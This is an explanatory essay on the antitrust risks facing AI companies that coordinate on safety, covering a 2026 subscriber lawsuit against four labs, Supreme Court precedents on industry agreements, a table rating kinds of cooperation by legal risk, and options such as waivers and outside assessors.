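On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay called for the industry to slow down together, four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). The plaintiffs argue that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he made them, and that slower progress makes a paid subscription worth less. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

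The plaintiffs object to rivals replacing "individual accountability" with collective restraint. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The suit may fail because executives who praise an idea on the same day have not necessarily agreed to anything with one another. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety, but each had recent incidents that would explain the decision without any deal. Still, a few public statements were enough to bring a lawsuit, which is likely to make the companies' lawyers more cautious about a formal pact.

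If AI companies made a pact, the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against the engineers' ban on price bidding would be a serious problem for them. They would argue that competition on speed leads to dangerous models, which is very close to the safety defence the court refused to consider. Arguing that AI also puts many people who are not customers at risk might not help, because the engineers had also claimed to be protecting the public.

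The ruling poses less legal risk to narrower agreements. No court has decided how it applies to AI safety, so the second column of this table is an inference from the court's 1978 reasoning and later cases.

| Agreement among AI companies | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Warn one another about security flaws | Low, if each company decides for itself how to respond |
| Run the same safety tests and publish the results | Fairly low, because customers can compare products |
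| Require the same safeguards before any release | Moderate, and higher if the rule shuts out smaller rivals |
| Limit how fast anyone develops new models | High, because the safety defence is close to the one the court rejected |

Penalties add antitrust risk. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to treat a cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal, but said the answer could change if the group had market power or controlled something a business needed to compete. An AI industry body could therefore expel a member fairly safely if expulsion had little effect on the member's business. Expulsion that cut a company off from computer chips or cloud services would deter violations, but a court would examine it far more closely. Judge Posner described a similar trade-off for the neurosurgeons' association.

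Amodei wrote that the government should mediate or "at least enable" talks between the companies, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. Both can be right, since the companies can already do a good deal of safety work separately, but a joint limit on the speed of AI development would be risky without legal protection.

A waiver can outlast its purpose and protect companies that use safety as an excuse to exclude rivals. Regulators could instead issue guidance on how the government intends to act, but that guidance would not bind private plaintiffs. The four subscribers could have sued even if the Justice Department had publicly approved of the talks.

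Companies can avoid most of this risk by dealing separately with an outside assessor, as Anthropic and OpenAI have each done with METR, because neither needs the other's consent. But separate contracts let each company negotiate its own redactions, scope and end date. If Congress or a state imposed the same terms on every company, the companies would not have to agree on anything among themselves.
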